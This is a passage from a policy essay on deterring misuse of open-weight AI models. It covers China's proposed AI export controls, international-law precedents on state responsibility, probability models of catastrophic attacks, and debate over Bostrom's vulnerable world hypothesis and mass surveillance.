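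The United States also promotes its own open-weight models, so a demand that China stop publishing would look like an attempt to remove a competitor. China's foreign ministry responded to the DeepSeek order by accusing Washington of stretching the idea of national security. China could more easily accept narrower requests, such as notice before publication, a period for outside testing, and removal of the most dangerous material from training data. By October the two governments had made progress on a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. The system might help investigators trace an attack, but it wouldn't delay a release.

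### What China has said and done about misuse

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry cited the risk of people using AI to generate malicious code and attack important information systems. The proposal would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

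China could restrict exports of models that have at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading abilities, according to *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026). Kimi K3 is above that size. The smaller models that individuals can run at home would be restricted only if they had one of those abilities.

Preventing misuse is only one reason for the proposal. The draft would also ban exports of core technology from models trained on sensitive national data. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, stresses keeping core technologies in the country.

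China's proposed export controls would exempt technology that is already public through open-source release, which gives developers a reason to publish before the rules take effect. The controls would also leave out access through a provider's interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). If that encouraged companies to offer their strongest models abroad only as hosted services, more misuse would leave a record. But Chinese companies would hold the records, and foreign police would need their help or Beijing's to see them.

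China's rules mostly cover AI services. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had duties on content, privacy and incident handling. These duties don't give the government power to recall copies that people abroad have downloaded.

Moonshot filtered the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. Zhang found little published by DeepSeek or MiniMax about who they expect to misuse their models.

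### Responsibility for what strangers do

If pressure fails, a government could try to hold the other state responsible for crimes that people commit with models its companies released, much as governments punish states that sponsor terrorism. That approach worked most clearly with Libya. After UN sanctions and a Scottish court's conviction of a Libyan intelligence officer, Libya accepted responsibility in 2003 for its officials' role in the 1988 Lockerbie bombing, which killed 270 people, and agreed to pay compensation.

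The comparison with state sponsorship fails first because the intent is different. A state sponsor arms a group because it wants the group to fight. The House Homeland Security Committee argues that China backs open models to win market share and make other countries dependent on them. Even if that is right, those goals don't include having strangers rob Korean banks.

The Chinese government also lacks the control over users that would make it responsible for their actions. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that the United States had broken international law by arming and training the Contra rebels. The court did not hold the United States responsible for the rebels' abuses, because there was no proof that it had effective control of the operations in which those abuses happened. A company that publishes weights has far less control over users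 than the United States had over the Contras, and the Chinese government has even less.

The third obstacle is traceability. Even if investigators could identify the model an attacker used, it might come from several countries. For example, a Chinese company might have trained it on the outputs of an American model, and a hobbyist in a third country might then have removed its safeguards. A rule that ignored these problems would hold China responsible for the Russian hackers who built a Chinese model into malware used against Ukraine, and Britain responsible for sexual images made with Stable Diffusion, which a London company helped to publish.

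A narrower claim would be that the state itself was careless. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mines in its waters that damaged British warships and killed 44 sailors. Nobody had proved that Albania laid the mines, but the court concluded that it must have known about them and had failed to warn ships. Applying this reasoning to published software would be new and contested. The case would be strongest if a government knew that a model could guide novices through making a biological weapon and let a company publish it anyway.

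China's proposed export controls would make that kind of claim easier to bring. At present Beijing can say that private companies decide what to publish. If exporting the largest models required a licence, officials would have examined and approved each one, and foreign governments could ask what those officials knew at the time. That would give Beijing a reason to refuse dangerous releases, but also a reason not to test models too closely, as with a company that fears lawsuits.

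## How well must deterrence work if one attack could be catastrophic?

Pressure on users, suppliers and foreign governments will deter some people and miss others. Whether that is good enough depends on the kind of harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 fraudsters each steal $5,000 a year, a total of $50 million. If the threat of prison persuades half of them to stop, losses fall to about $25 million, which is well worth having even though 5,000 people are still stealing. Suppose instead that 10,000 people could each start an epidemic that kills millions. Deterring half of them would leave 5,000 people, any one of whom could still cause a catastrophe.

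### The chance that anyone succeeds

Let *p* be the real chance that one person attempts such an attack and succeeds within a year. (In the decision rule, *p* was the person's own estimate of success.) The chance that this person doesn't succeed is 1 − *p*. If there are *N* such people and their results are independent, the chance that none of them succeeds is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

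1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Deterrence lowers *p* by making people less likely to try, and barriers lower it by making attempts fail. The table's figures are for 10,000 people and are only illustrative, because nobody knows the actual number of people or the value of *p*.

| Chance per person per year | Expected successes per year | At least one in a year | At least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 63% | over 99.9% |
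| 1 in 20,000 (halved) | 0.5 | 39% | 99.3% |
| 1 in 100,000 (cut by nine tenths) | 0.1 | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.001 | 0.1% | 1% |

Over ten years, the risk grows as much as it would in one year with ten times as many people. A policy that removes 90% of the danger therefore leaves a country with as much risk over a decade as it would have faced in one year without the policy. Keeping the ten-year risk to about 1% requires a thousandfold cut in *p*.

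Halving *p* still halves the expected number of attacks and doubles the average wait for the first one, from one year to two. If society can recover from an attack, as it can from fraud, each one prevented is a benefit. The chance of at least one success matters most when the first would do irreparable damage. Halving *p* reduces that chance by a larger proportion when *p* is already small. At 1 in 10 million, it cuts the chance almost exactly in half.

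### Are the attempts independent?

The formula assumes that one person's chance of success doesn't depend on whether others succeed. That assumption fails when people rely on the same AI model, because they may all receive the same bad advice. Shared causes like this can make a catastrophe less likely but much larger. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model's method works at all, and that if it does, each of 10,000 users has a 1% chance of success. The average chance per person is still 1 in 10,000, but the chance that anyone succeeds is only about 1%, rather than the 63% the formula gives. If the method does work, though, about 100 people would succeed.

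Some events can make an attack more likely by affecting many people at once. A capable new open-weight model raises everyone's chances when it is released, and a widely reported attack may inspire imitators. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) similarly warns that multiplying the chances of avoiding each existential outcome, such as extinction or humanity's permanent loss of power, generally doesn't give the chance of avoiding them all, because the outcomes may overlap or share causes.

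Differences between people also raise the chance that somebody succeeds, even if the average chance per person stays the same. Sotos (2017) notes in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* that if one person has acquired the means specifically to end civilisation and is certain to use them, the average for everyone else is irrelevant.

### Published estimates

Sotos used the formula to estimate how long a civilisation might last once many individuals could end it. As a rough measure of how many people have the skill, Sotos counted about 180,000 authors with five or more scientific articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) calculates that if each of them had a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a civilisation-ending plague, there would be a 50% chance of one within 3.8 years. With 2,755 capable people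 or organisations, it would take 251 years to reach a 50% chance.

These results depend on assumptions that are much less certain than the arithmetic. Nobody has measured the one-in-a-million figure. Sotos assumes a genetic technique that nobody has yet described and a weapon that never fails once someone uses it. A person must also be able to make and deliver the weapon, and having written five articles on genetics is poor evidence of that ability.

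*A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn, 2006) applies similar reasoning to a few organised groups. In its example, two groups each have a 30% chance per year of trying to obtain a nuclear bomb or the material for one, and 5.6% of attempts end in an explosion. The resulting risk of an explosion is 3.4% a year and 29% over ten years.

Bunn then considers a modest policy that removes a fifth of the groups and cuts the success rate of the rest by 40%, and reports that the ten-year risk falls to 9.4%. That calculation applies the 40% cut to the yearly risk of 3.4% instead of the 5.6% success rate. With the correct figure, the ten-year risk is about 15%, which is still roughly half of what it would be without the policy. Bunn also expects groups to make fewer attempts if they think they will probably fail, which would reduce the risk further.

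Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, doubt that such estimates mean much. Experts have put the yearly chance of a nuclear terrorist attack anywhere from one in three billion to more than one in two, and there are no past cases to check these estimates against. The models also treat an attacker's choices as fixed, although attackers adapt to new defences. Downes and Hobbs would use the models to find out where experts disagree. The formula can likewise show which assumptions matter, but it can't be used to estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

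### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered an easy way to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not keep the secret for long or remove the materials from circulation, and some people would use the bomb.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. At present, states can't reliably stop individuals from preparing an attack, and they can't reliably work together to solve the hardest global problems. People also have very diverse motives,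 and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them too.

Bostrom thinks deterrence makes sense but would be inadequate against people willing to devastate civilisation even at great harm to themselves, even if every attacker were certain to be caught. He estimates that halving the number of such people would cut this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether a new technology would let one attacker devastate civilisation or whether it would take thousands. Halving the group prevents catastrophe only if the number of attackers needed lies between the group's new size and its old one. If that number is equally likely to fall within any power of ten, halving covers about 0.3 of one power of ten, which is 10% of a range of three powers of ten and 5% of a range of six.

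Bostrom therefore considers much stronger preventive policing. In the most extreme version, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behaviour, and officials review what it flags. The tags would record whatever people typed, so running an open model on a disconnected computer would no longer hide what they were doing. Bostrom calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. Governments might have to build it in advance and leave it mostly unused, because a dangerous discovery could spread within days.

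Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question and doesn't judge whether such surveillance would be worthwhile overall.

Surveillance would have to meet a nearly impossible standard, by the same arithmetic that makes deterrence look inadequate. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual. One in a million would be about 8,000 people worldwide. If all of them tried and any one could cause the catastrophe, a system that stopped 99.9% of them would almost certainly miss at least one. To have a 90% chance of stopping them all, its chance of missing each person could be no more than about 1 in 76,000.

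### Objections

Individuals and small groups have never caused anything close to this much harm. In the blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making small groups more destructive, and has seen no data series showing this. Hanson also worries that planning around very unlikely extremes leads to bad policy, just as lawyers say that "bad cases make bad law".

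The historical record rules out a high yearly risk of a catastrophic attack, but not a moderate one. If the risk had been 10% a year, there would have been only a 4% chance of going 30 years without such an attack. At 2% a year, the chance would have been 55%. A 2% yearly risk would still be alarming, because it adds up to 45% over the next 30 years. The record is also weak evidence about the risk from a technology that didn't exist during those years.

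Practical obstacles are a stronger reason for doubt. A mass-casualty attack needs materials, laboratory skill, production and delivery as well as advice, and novices who used mid-2025 models did no better at laboratory tasks. If an attack has four steps and an attacker has a 10% chance of completing each, the overall chance of success is 1 in 10,000. A better model that made one step certain would raise that chance to 1 in 1,000. At those odds, if 10,000 people tried, at least one would almost certainly succeed. The obstacles protect well only while few people try or several steps remain hard.

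Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, describes the opposing "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that such easy means of destruction are extremely unlikely to appear. Nielsen treats the two hypotheses as ends of a range, and thinks where the world falls between them depends partly on circumstances people can change. For example, how far a new disease spreads depends on how well people's immune systems already respond to it.

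Other critics think the proposed remedy could be as dangerous as the threat. Hobson and Corry argue in *Existential security* (2023) that emergency powers claimed in humanity's name could end up serving a global security elite. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) finds that AI has greatly reduced the cost and labour of mass surveillance, and that authoritarian practices also occur outside authoritarian states. Bostrom concedes that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and leave dissenters with nowhere to hide.

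The same formula applies to the danger that a worldwide surveillance system falls into the hands of a permanent tyranny. At an illustrative 1% chance each year, the chance over 50 years would be 39%. Bostrom also expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners.

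Surveillance might even create attackers. Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* argues that the apocalyptic residual isn't a fixed group, and that totalitarian rule drives people into it. Its main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after Red Guards kill her father. A fictional example is no evidence of how often this happens, but attacks rose after internment in Northern Ireland, which makes the worry more credible.

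Ćirković would instead map possible technologies in advance, so that governments could steer research away from the worst ones. The map might also help attackers find the dangerous ones. In Bostrom's story, the physicist Leo Szilard faces the same problem, because he can't persuade colleagues to drop the research without telling them why it is dangerous.

### Threats, barriers and preparations

Suppose 1,000 people a year would attempt a mass-casualty attack, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and a successful attack would kill a million people. About a tenth of the domestic terrorists in an American database intended to die, so suppose threats of punishment can deter all but 100 of the 1,000. Suppose also that barriers cut the success rate by 90%, and preparations cut the deaths from a successful attack by the same proportion.

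| Measures | Chance of at least one success in a year | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| none | 63% | 1,000,000 |
| the best possible threats | 10% | 100,000 |
| barriers | 10% | 100,000 |
| threats and barriers | 1% | 10,000 |
| threats, barriers and preparations | 1% | 1,000 |

In this example, threats and barriers do equally well, but longer prison sentences won't deter the remaining 100 people, whereas stronger barriers could still lower their chance of success. Threats would deter fewer people if more attackers were willing to die. Among American mass shooters, 71% were suicidal beforehand or intended to die in the attack. If the same share of the 1,000 couldn't be deterred, deterring everyone else would lower the chance of at least one success only from 63% to 51%.

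The table probably overstates how well threats and barriers combine, because people who aren't deterred by threats may also be the most persistent. If barriers only halved these people's success rate, the chance of at least one success would be about 5% instead of 1%.

Preparations can turn a catastrophe into something society can survive, though they don't change the chance of an attack. If cases of a new disease double every five days, detecting it 15 days earlier lets the response begin with an eighth as many cases. Preparations also help against natural epidemics and accidents.

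This is partly why researchers have begun to give resilience more weight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) added it as a fourth research area, alongside assessing risks, developing systems safely and controlling them after release, because growing misuse had shown that prevention alone was not enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also expects safeguards to fail in some cases. Özcan and colleagues warn that preparation should reinforce controls on AI, not replace them.

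Preparation may do little to limit the harm from some attacks. Bostrom suggests that no protective technology may be possible against nuclear weapons, and Sotos argues that defences generally lag behind new means of attack. When nothing could contain the damage, protection has to come mainly from barriers to the attack itself. If an open-weight model contains dangerous knowledge, the developer has to put those barriers in place before publishing the weights.
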